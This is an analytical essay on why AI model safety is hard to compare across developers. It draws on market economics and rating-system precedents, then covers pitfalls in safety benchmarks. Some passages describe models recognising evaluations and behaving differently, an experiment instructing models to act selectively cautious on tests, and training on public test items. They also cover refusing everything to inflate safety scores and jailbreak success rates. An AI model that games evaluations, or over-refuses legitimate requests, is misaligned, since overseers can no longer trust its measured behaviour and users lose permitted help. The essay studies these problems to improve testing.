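The hospital can rule out the weakest models, but it can't reliably reward the developer with the best safeguards. Any developer can call its model the safest, and there is no shared test to disprove the claim. Economists have studied such markets since 1970, and their work suggests that the lack of a shared test weakens developers' incentive to build good safeguards. This argument applies mainly to safety that buyers want for themselves, such as a model that doesn't leak patient records, because better information wouldn't make them pay to protect strangers.

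### When buyers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars, the bad ones being "lemons" in American slang, to explain how hidden quality can destroy a market. Owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average. In Akerlof's example, quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth x to its owner but 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The cars on offer therefore have an average quality of p/2, which a buyer values at 0.75p, so nobody will pay p and no cars sell at any price.

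A car owner is stuck with the car's quality, but an AI developer can choose how safe to make a model. Suppose ten developers sell equally capable models. Customers would pay $10 per million tokens for a model with strong safeguards and $6 for one without, and supplying them costs $8 and $5. Strong safeguards are worth $4 to customers and cost $3, so every model should have them. If customers can't tell the models apart, they pay the average value:

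| Developers with strong safeguards | Price | Profit with safeguards | Profit without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.00 | $2.00 | – |
| 9 | $9.60 | $1.60 | $4.60 |
| 5 | $8.00 | $0 | $3.00 |
| 4 | $7.60 | a loss of $0.40 | $2.60 |
| 0 | $6.00 | – | $1.00 |

A developer that drops its safeguards saves $3 and lowers the market price by only $0.40, so all ten developers drop them. Each then earns $1 instead of $2. With only two developers, dropping the safeguards would lower the price by $2, which is still less than the saving, so both would still drop them.

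AI sales have not collapsed. Customers can see what a model can do and will pay for that even if they know little about its safety. The theory therefore predicts a thriving market with weak safeguards rather than no market.

A well-known brand can help, because a developer with many repeat customers has more to lose from a scandal. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) reports that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Hygiene still improved significantly when restaurants had to post their inspection grades, so reputation alone had not been enough.

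Hidden quality also undermines one of the more hopeful results about competition. In Tsoy's model, a developer earns some revenue from safety because the companies that build on its AI know how much safety data it has collected when they negotiate the fee. If they couldn't observe this, collecting more data wouldn't raise a flat subscription fee, and the developer would have no reason to collect any.

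*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose among AI systems of unknown quality. Its 330 participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In each of 30 rounds, a participant could answer alone or hand the question to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw accuracy labels, but a third of the lemons had labels showing a high score.

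| Lemons among the ten systems | Share of all systems that are good | Share of systems with a high score that are good | Extra correct answers per ten questions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

An imperfect label was most useful where most systems were good. A separate group faced nine lemons and one good system, with enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They got about three more questions in ten right than people who saw only names, but they handed over just 58% of their questions.

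People without labels also adjusted too little to the number of lemons, using AI too rarely when lemons were scarce and too often when they were common. In Akerlof's model, buyers offer less for a product that might be a lemon. If real buyers don't, careless developers can charge more than their models are worth, and careful ones still gain nothing. The experiment probably makes learning easier than it is in practice, because participants found out after every round whether the answer was right, while a hospital could use a model for years without learning how well it resists an attack.

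### Why developers can stay silent

A developer with good safeguards could publish its test results. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that when sellers of good products disclose their quality, buyers can also identify the bad ones. Suppose four developers know what share of jailbreak attempts their models withstand: 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, 60%, so the developer with 90% gains by publishing. Customers then expect an average of 50% from the other three, so the developer with 70% publishes too. That leaves an average of 40%, so the developer with 50% also publishes, and customers can infer that the last model is the worst.

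Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked reliably, nobody would need to make disclosure compulsory. But Harbaugh and To note that in practice firms often don't disclose. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, treats the reasons for this as one of the field's main theoretical questions.

One reason customers can't easily compare the safety of AI models is that each developer picks its own test. Suppose there are three jailbreak tests. Model A withstands 90%, 80% and 70% of the attacks in them, and Model B withstands 90%, 50% and 40%. If each developer publishes only its best result, both report 90%. A customer might suspect that the missing scores are bad, but there are more than 100 safety benchmarks and no developer runs them all, so a missing score may mean only that nobody ran the test.

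Developers can still use the same excuse when there is a single agreed test, if running it is optional. Suppose customers think there is only a 50% chance that any of the four developers has run it. Developers that ran it and scored 90% or 70% will publish, while those that scored 50% or 30% will not. Customers will expect a silent developer's model to withstand about 53% of attacks, since it may be a good model that nobody tested. A developer whose model withstands 30% therefore gains a lot by saying nothing. If every developer had to run the test, and customers knew this, the excuse would no longer work, even if publication stayed voluntary.

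Customers also have to believe the result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to present their models favourably and may disclose selectively, and it suggests outside audits and independent benchmarks as checks. But an outside check does little for customers if its findings stay secret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside a developer, points out that announcing only that a review took place doesn't tell the public what it found. A standard rating would let readers compare developers, but only if the reviews had similar scope and methods.

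Even good firms sometimes choose not to disclose verified results. *Incomplete Disclosure* studied a voluntary system of hygiene grades in Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants posted their grades online after only 58% of inspections. Among A restaurants, the better ones were less likely to post than the weaker ones. The study's preferred explanation is that the best restaurants felt no need to prove themselves, while the weaker As and better Bs used their grades to stand out. Customers who assumed that an unposted grade was a bad one would have avoided some of the cleanest kitchens in the county.

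Publishing can also help a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. The warning also suggests to a rival that the lab has made progress, so the rival may bring forward its own research. A subsidy for warnings produces more of them but also makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. If the lab's only reason to warn is to make a shared accident less likely, Ding finds that voluntary warnings lower the expected risk despite the rival's response. But the risk of helping a competitor gives a developer another reason to stay quiet, particularly about tests of what its models can do.

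### When only capability counts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should pay somebody whose job includes work that is hard to measure. A school can measure its pupils' test scores but not their curiosity, so teachers who earn bonuses for test scores may neglect curiosity. Some may also cheat, as a teacher in South Carolina did in 1989 when she gave pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

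In the model, a worker divides effort t among several tasks, at a personal cost C(t), and produces a benefit B(t) for the employer. The employer sees only noisy signals of the work and pays a bonus at rate α on each signal. The worker chooses the effort that maximises expected pay minus personal cost, and the best contract maximises B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα given that choice. The last term is the cost of making pay depend partly on luck, where r is the worker's dislike of risk and Σ describes the noise in the signals.

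When the measure of a worker's performance on a task is very noisy, a bonus for that task mostly rewards luck, so the employer keeps it small. If tasks compete for the worker's attention, a large bonus for the measurable ones would draw effort away from the rest. The employer may therefore do best to keep every bonus small, or to pay only a fixed wage, even if it can measure some of the work very well.

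Customers are in a similar position to the employer when they pay for AI. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, with c working on capability and s on safety, and the product is worth 8√c + 6√s to customers. If customers could measure both, they would pay for both, and the developer would put 36 researchers on safety. If they can measure only capability, they pay 8√c, and a developer that cares only about revenue puts nobody on safety. The table adds a case where a rough safety test lets customers reward half of the safety they get, and two where the developer has some concern of its own for safety, worth 2√s to it:

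| What the developer responds to | Researchers on safety | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward for capability and safety | 36 | 100 |
| Full reward for capability, half for safety | 12 | 96 |
| Full reward for capability only | 0 | 80 |
| Full reward for capability, plus its own concern for safety | 6 | 92 |
| Half the reward for capability, plus its own concern for safety | 20 | 98 |

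A rough safety test recovers most of the loss in this example if the developer can't score higher without improving safety. The last two rows illustrate Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. Halving the reward for capability makes customers better off, because the developer's own concern for safety then has more influence. By the same logic, better capability benchmarks can reduce safety work unless safety tests improve too. Stanford HAI found that nearly all leading developers report standard capability scores but few report shared safety ones, which suggests that AI is in roughly this position.

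An employer can cut a bonus that distorts its workers' priorities, but thousands of separate customers can't agree to pay less for capability. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss other remedies that apply to AI developers. One is to give the hard-to-measure work to different people, as developers do when they set up safety teams. This helps only if management protects the team's budget, and OpenAI's safety team reportedly never received the computing power it was promised. Another is to restrict competing activities. For example, a rule requiring a month of attack testing before each new model's release would protect time for safety work even if nobody could measure how safe the model was at the end.

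The example assumes that safety and capability compete for the same researchers, which is less true of work that serves both.

### Insurers, regulators and the weakest model

Insurers that can't tell safe models from unsafe ones are in the position of Akerlof's uninformed buyers. Suppose half of the businesses seeking cover use a safe model and will claim an average of $20,000 a year, while the other half use an unsafe one and will claim $100,000. An insurer that can't distinguish them has to charge at least $60,000. If the businesses with safe models know their own risk and will pay no more than $30,000, they drop out, and the premium for the rest rises to $100,000. Akerlof used this reasoning to explain why older Americans struggled to buy medical insurance before Medicare. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital cover, compared with 31% of those over 65.

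Businesses may know as little about their models as the insurer does. In that case, no business has a special reason to drop out, and the insurer can sell cover to all of them at $60,000. But a business that switches to a safer model gets no discount.

Tomei and colleagues therefore want standardised disclosures that insurers, investors and buyers could all use. They also hope insurance will discourage "safety-washing", or exaggerating how safe a product is. Insurers have good reason to be sceptical of safety claims because they lose money when they believe false ones, but they still need evidence to check them.

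A regulator that wants to set a minimum level of safety has to specify the test first. Suppose a rule required a jailbreak success rate below 5% in biology. On Gray Swan's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass if attackers got one attempt but would probably fail if they got ten.

Without a common measure of safety, lawmakers have often used the amount of computation used in training instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. These thresholds are easy to check, but they are at best a guide to what a model can do. A developer also can't get below them by adding safeguards.

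A June 2026 US executive order provides for a more direct measure, a classified benchmark of hacking ability to define which models count as "covered frontier models". In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who helped to set up the government's AI testing centre, calls this a good first step but argues for public tests alongside it. These would show what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. A classified benchmark can help officials decide which models to examine, but the hospital can't use it to choose a supplier, and a developer can't win customers by doing well on it.

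The lack of a common measure also makes it harder to find the weakest model, which matters because people blocked by one model can switch to another. Suppose 100 fraudsters try a well-protected model and it stops 90 of them. If two-thirds of those 90 switch to an equally capable but unprotected model and succeed, the first developer has prevented only 30 frauds. Stopping all 100 would raise that number to about 33, if the same share switched and succeeded. But if the second developer's safeguards stopped half of the 60 who switched, the total would rise to 60.

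The careful developer's safeguards therefore do more good when its rivals have decent safeguards too. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 suggest that the model with the weakest safeguards can be a leading company's flagship product. A published ranking would let customers and regulators put pressure on that company. Fraudsters could also use the ranking to choose a model, but many could find a weak one themselves by trying a few. This risk is greater with open-weight models, because a developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

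### What restaurant grades and crash tests changed

Los Angeles County provides the best-known evidence that publishing ratings changes what firms do. The county had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to display the results. After a television report showed filthy kitchens in November 1997, the county began issuing letter grades in January 1998, with an A for scores of 90 or more out of 100. Some cities in the county required restaurants to post their grades from the start, while in others posting was voluntary at first.

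Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 through inspection and tax records. Before grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once posting the cards was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by 0.7% at B restaurants and fell by 1% at C restaurants. Average scores rose by 4.4 points where posting was compulsory and by 3.25 where it was voluntary, after allowing for changes in how inspectors scored.

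The small difference between compulsory and voluntary posting could mean that unravelling works once everyone has a result in the same format. But Jin and Leslie acknowledge that restaurants in the voluntary cities may have improved because they expected posting to become compulsory.

Scores can also rise because inspectors become more lenient. Jin and Leslie argued against this explanation by showing that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grading after Jin and Leslie's study came out, and that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates they identified.

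Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the fall probably had another cause. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, and illness then dropped sharply across the region. The original method gives almost the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but they too found no significant difference between Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California. They suggest that grading in Los Angeles may have improved restaurants nearby.

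That is possible, but it is very hard to credit a policy with a benefit that appears equally in places without it. The reanalysis also doesn't prove that grading had no effect. Ho and colleagues note that better methods can't reliably detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. They did not re-examine scores or revenue, so the evidence that customers responded still stands. But without a fall in illness that can be credited to grading, it is much harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors.

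Later work suggests that it matters where people see a rating. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants led to a further 9% drop. For AI, this favours putting a safety grade next to price and capability scores rather than deep in a long system card.

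AI developers have nothing like the Los Angeles system, in which government inspectors visited every restaurant without warning and scored them all on one scale. A single scale also suits hygiene because diners want roughly the same thing from it. In a Stanford GSB article (2005), Leslie cautioned that a single grade would work less well for health insurers, because some customers want low costs and others want the best care. AI customers also want different things. For example, a bank and a virology laboratory would disagree about how many biology questions a model should refuse.

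Crash tests show more clearly that firms will redesign a product to improve its rating. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit that American car insurers fund, introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Of the first 11 cars it tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, only three earned either of the top two ratings out of four. By 2016, according to the institute, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned the top rating.

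Some manufacturers had strengthened mainly the side that the institute tested. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. It began publishing passenger-side ratings the following year. The driver-side test had still protected drivers, but passengers generally got comparable protection only after their side was tested too, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

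A shared jailbreak test could plausibly lead to similar improvements in AI, since developers already know how to build better filters. But car buyers were paying to protect themselves and their families, while AI guardrails often protect people other than the buyer. Attackers also invent new jailbreaks, a problem that crash tests don't have. And developers could train a model on the test without making it safer in general, which is a large part of why a trustworthy benchmark is hard to build.

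### Surgeons' report cards and credit ratings

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards showing the death rates of heart bypass patients for individual hospitals and surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after publication. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also gave surgeons a reason to avoid the sickest. Relative to other states, the average severity of bypass patients' illness in the two states fell by about 4–5%, as measured by their hospital costs in the previous year. Overall, treatment became more expensive and outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. The study concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

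Surgeons may be tempted to turn away sicker patients because doing so lowers their death rates. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 healthier patients, of whom 1% die, and 100 sicker ones, of whom 9% die, for an overall death rate of 5%. If the surgeon turns away half of the sicker patients, the rate falls to about 3.7% with no improvement in skill. New York and Pennsylvania adjusted their figures for patients' condition, but a surgeon can notice signs of risk that the adjustment misses.

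AI developers can do much the same by making a model refuse every question close to a dangerous subject. Its rate of harmful answers falls, but it also refuses to help legitimate researchers, just as the surgeons turned away patients. A published safety score should therefore come with a score for over-refusal on difficult but harmless questions. Tests such as SecureBio's BioTIER already measure both, so testers can avoid the worst of this problem by choosing the right questions.

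Credit ratings show what can happen when firms pay for their own assessments. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government, found that the rating agency Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received it that year. House prices fell much further than the agencies' models allowed for, so these figures alone don't show that the fees caused the mistakes.

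*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) provides cleaner evidence from the 1970s. For a few years, Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

Stahl and Strausz (2017) show that certification makes a market more transparent when sellers pay for it than when buyers do, and that the certifier also earns more. If good firms routinely buy certificates, a firm without one looks bad, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's argument. But this works only if certificates are hard for bad firms to get. In Jiang and colleagues' data, Standard & Poor's raised its ratings only where it had most to gain from pleasing the company, such as on bonds that promised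 high fees or were of lower quality. If AI developers could choose and pay their own safety testers, the pressure for a lenient result would probably also be greatest for the models least likely to pass.

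## Why is a trustworthy shared safety benchmark hard to build?

Crash tests and surgeons' report cards suggest that people improve whatever a rating measures. If an AI safety benchmark measures the wrong thing, developers will probably improve the wrong thing. Test designers have good remedies for some of the difficulties but only partial ones for the rest.

### What does a safety score measure?

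People who design exams use a method called item response theory to work out what a set of questions measures. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and on the question's difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the level of ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. Discrimination is how sharply that chance rises with ability around that level.

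Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in August. They counted a safe response as a correct answer, so a difficult item is one that even relatively safe models tend to fail (*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 2026). The probability of a safe response is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination.

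Suppose a safer model (θ = 1) and a less safe one (θ = −1) respond to an item with a difficulty of 0. If the item's discrimination is 2, the safer model responds safely 88% of the time and the less safe one 12%. If the discrimination is 0.5, the rates are 62% and 38%, and a tester learns much less from the answer.

The researchers collected responses from up to 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. They then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for the abilities behind the results. If the benchmarks all measured one thing called safety, a single ability would explain most of the differences between models. It explained only 47%. Two abilities explained 69%, and three explained 77%:

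| Ability | Benchmarks that reflect it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard pointing the other way |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Models that do well on HarmBench usually do well on SORRY-Bench too (a correlation of 0.89), so running both adds little. Scores on both correlate negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), because that test rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found a near-zero correlation, perhaps because it took some of its harmless prompts from BOLD, a set of mostly innocuous prompts about demographic groups, which even a strict model has little reason to refuse.

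The third ability is less convincing. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by checking for preset strings of text, so their results may correlate partly because they share a grading method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't clearly decide between two abilities and three.

They also found that testers could skip most items. An item provides information in proportion to a²P(1 − P), where a is how sharply the item separates models of different ability and P is the model's chance of passing it. An item that a model passes 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information as an equally discriminating one that it passes half the time. An adaptive test re-estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative item left. About ten such items were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench,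 SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, which cuts the cost of running them by 97–99%. The error was 18–34% lower than with ten random items. This advantage fades quickly as items are added, and with 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

With a short test, a small auditor could assess many more models, and a developer could test a model repeatedly during training. But the short test only predicts the score on the long one, and the study doesn't show that this score predicts how safely a model behaves in use.

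A single benchmark score can also combine several distinct abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) analysed HarmBench results for 81 models from Stanford's HELM Safety project. Half of the prompts are plain harmful requests, a quarter place the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. A statistical model that gave each AI model a separate ability for each type of prompt predicted unseen results better than the best statistical model with a single ability (an average error, or log-loss, of 0.258 against 0.322). Two AI models could therefore get the same score even if one recites copyrighted song lyrics and the other helps with chemical weapons.

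Safety benchmarks may partly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined models' results on capability tests into one score and compared it with their safety results. They reported that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability and training compute, including tests of truthfulness and of resistance to fixed attacks. Tests of bias and of resistance to adaptive attacks tracked capability much less, and more capable models tended to do worse on measures of weaponisation risk. A developer could therefore advertise an improvement as safety progress when it was a by-product of greater capability, which customers already pay for.

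Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on 2026 models, but the UK study allows a partial check. If two scores each correlate with capability at 0.8, they must correlate with each other at 0.28 or more. Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlate at 0.01, so at most one of them can mainly measure capability. Testers can reduce the problem by reporting each ability separately, beside the model's capability score.

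### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, warns that test results can therefore overstate or understate a model's safety. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and argues that safety scores can become "optimistic upper bounds" when models recognise that they are being tested. It also argues that there are several kinds of recognition, so a claim that a model doesn't notice tests means little unless the tester specifies which kind.

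Reading what a model writes isn't a reliable way to check whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a gap between what models represent internally about being tested and what they put into words. In the Olmo family of open models, this recognition was already present after the first stage of training. It grew when developers trained the models on example answers, then stayed stable. Recognition can therefore arise without any training meant to produce it.

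Item response theory offers a partial remedy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models got this instruction for every item, others only for their weakest subject or after a trigger phrase. Selective caution produced a pattern in which a model passed hard items but failed easy ones. A check for such patterns caught at least 80% of the selective cases under every wording of the instruction. It caught only 35% of the cases where the model was cautious throughout, but comparing a model's ability with its own earlier results caught 84% of those cases.

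The first check also flags 10% of honest models. If 50 of 1,000 models cheated selectively and the check caught 45 of them, it would also flag 95 honest ones, so a flag is a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating. The models in the experiment were following a simple instruction. A model that had learned in training to hide the difference could be much harder to catch.

### Leaked questions and secret ones

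A model may also score well because its training data included the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on web text that included a maths test. With a single copy of the test in the data, models did better than the paper estimated they could with any amount of training on data without the test. The largest model had 344 million parameters, so the effect may differ in size for leading models. In a safety test, leaked prompts could teach a model to refuse those requests without making it more careful about others.

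Testers can check whether benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training data, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that no single method finds every kind of leak. A report of "no contamination detected" depends on the method and on how much access the tester had. New questions avoid the problem, but someone has to keep writing them.

Another option is to keep the questions private. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST, the US standards agency, announced a programme in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data. But outsiders can't easily check the quality of a secret test. Stewart and colleagues could examine HarmBench only because HELM Safety publishes each model's score on each prompt.

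Canada's AI safety institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand and trust the results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this position as "selective disclosure". Under this approach, evaluators would explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous material and details of jailbreaks.

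A benchmark can also have public and secret halves, as AILuminate does. If a model refuses 98% of the public prompts but only 85% of equally difficult secret ones, its developer probably trained it on the public half. Independent experts could inspect the secret half under a confidentiality agreement.

### How a useless model can win

A benchmark that contains only harmful requests gives its top score to a model that refuses everything. Consider four invented models. The last column averages six tests, five of harmful requests and one of harmless ones, which is how the UK study's eight benchmarks divide if one leaves out TruthfulQA and Health-ORSC:

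| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average of the two | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| Very cautious | 99% | 50% | 74.5% | 91% |
| Discriminating | 88% | 95% | 91.5% | 89% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 17% |

The useless first model scores highest if only harmful requests count, and the discriminating model scores highest if harmful and legitimate requests count equally. The very cautious model has the highest average across the six tests, although it refuses half of the legitimate users. Adding a test of over-refusal is therefore not enough if the other tests outnumber it.

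No statistical method can determine how heavily a benchmark should weigh over-refusal against safety failures, because customers differ in how much over-refusal they can accept. Testers can publish both scores and let buyers weigh them, but a regulator would have to choose the weights.

### Graders that disagree

People can't read millions of responses, so testers use AI models to grade them. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, had two OpenAI models grade the same 190 responses. GPT-4o classified 12.1% of them as complying with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 classified 4.7% that way. *MUSE* used GPT-5.2 as its grader because GPT-4o also generated the platform's attacks and was one of the models under test.

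Changing the grader can reverse the ranking of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a jailbreak's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a grader that applied fixed rules. With a ChatGPT grader, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI graders with human labels on 6,442 samples from typical attack tests and found that, on average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. Some graders do far better, but even a small error rate matters when testers compare the best models. FAR.AI's graders had a false alarm rate of 2.3%, so a model that never failed would appear to fail 2.3% of the time. Gray Swan's failure rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in biology, from a different test, was only 2.9%.

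Testers can correct for a grader's errors by having people check a random sample of its grades. Suppose the grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe responses. The true failure rate is then (observed rate − f)/(s − f). With FAR.AI's figures of s = 76% and f = 2.3%, an observed rate of 20% implies a true rate of about 24%. The correction is fair only if the grader's error rates are the same for every model, so people should check a sample from each one.

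### Which product did the test cover?

When products such as Fable and Mythos share a model but have different filters, a score for the model may not describe either product. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that testers should examine the whole system in the setting where people will use it. A buyer would learn more from such a test, but the result would apply to fewer products.

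A practical compromise is to label each score with the product, filter settings, access tier and date. Testers can then check whether the product has changed since. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent 500 selected prompts to each of 16 online services and compared the answers with earlier ones. They correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind the services. A developer could change an outer filter without affecting those answers, so testers would also need prompts that trigger the filters.

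### Old tests and new risks

Even a good benchmark becomes less useful once most models do well on it. HELM Safety's scores have bunched near the top, and on three of its four sets of harmful requests, models now pass 92–94% of the items on average. Testers can add harder items, but scores from different years are then comparable only if some items stay the same or testers measure the difficulty of the new ones.

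The risks also change. A test of single questions and answers couldn't have predicted the Hugging Face break-in. To find such behaviour, testers have to give an agent tools and a long task, then watch what it does. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that benchmarks focus almost exclusively on accuracy, which is not enough to describe how an AI system behaves. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks might fail harmlessly in the other 5% or delete a customer's files.

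### What a clean record can't rule out

If a model passes 300 independent trials, testers can rule out only failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. A model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. A model with that failure rate would give about 10,000 dangerous answers to a million dangerous requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

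Real trials are also rarely independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions provide less evidence than 300 different questions. Attackers search for a prompt that works and reuse it instead of picking prompts at random, so a model's failure rate can jump from almost zero to almost 100% once they find one.

A pass rate counts a rude joke and working instructions for a nerve agent as one failure each. Testers can report severe failures separately and record how much effort the first successful attack took. These measures still don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, which also depends on how many people want to cause one and what else they need.

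An uplift study tests more directly whether a model is harmful, by comparing people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. But the results quickly go out of date as models improve. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reread the conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial in which AI had not helped beginners. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. The original trial is therefore weak evidence that a current model is harmless.

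### What governments have agreed

Government AI institutes have agreed on how to run some tests, but not yet on how to test guardrails. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. NAAIMES completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document advises outside evaluators who use existing tests.

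The document covers many of the problems above. It recommends that evaluators define exactly what they want to measure, check that the test can still separate the best models, and use the same scoring rules and graders for every model. They should also check AI graders against human judgements, report the uncertainty in their results, and record whether safeguards were on. Finally, they should report any sign that a model recognised the test, without assuming that a model didn't recognise it just because its written output shows no such sign.

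The network is less strict about prompts. A prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do, so evaluators may adapt prompts to each model when they want to find its best performance. They should adjust the prompts using one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and report results only from the rest. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the prompts until the model happened to do well on the reported questions.

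The document mostly concerns tests of capability. It explicitly leaves out attacks on safeguards, and even automated refusal tests, and it excludes agents, tests of how models tend to behave, and uplift studies. It sets no pass mark and selects no common benchmark. The hospital in the earlier example could use it to judge whether somebody had run a capability test competently, but not to decide which of two models has better guardrails. According to UK AISI, the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

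In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft of recommended practices, SP 2400-801, on November 24, 2026. SI stands for super intelligence. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, so the practices may still change.

Developers such as OpenAI and Meta measure uplift against different baselines, so an agreed method would be useful. Researchers have not settled how to run uplift studies. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets out the methodological problems and possible solutions.

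### Is it too early for a standard?

In early 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". A standard adopted now could therefore lock in poor tests. If regulators had required HELM Safety's four refusal tests when the project started in November 2024, three of them would now barely distinguish between models, and none would cover agents. Developers might still be tuning their models to pass the tests, because official rules are slow to change.

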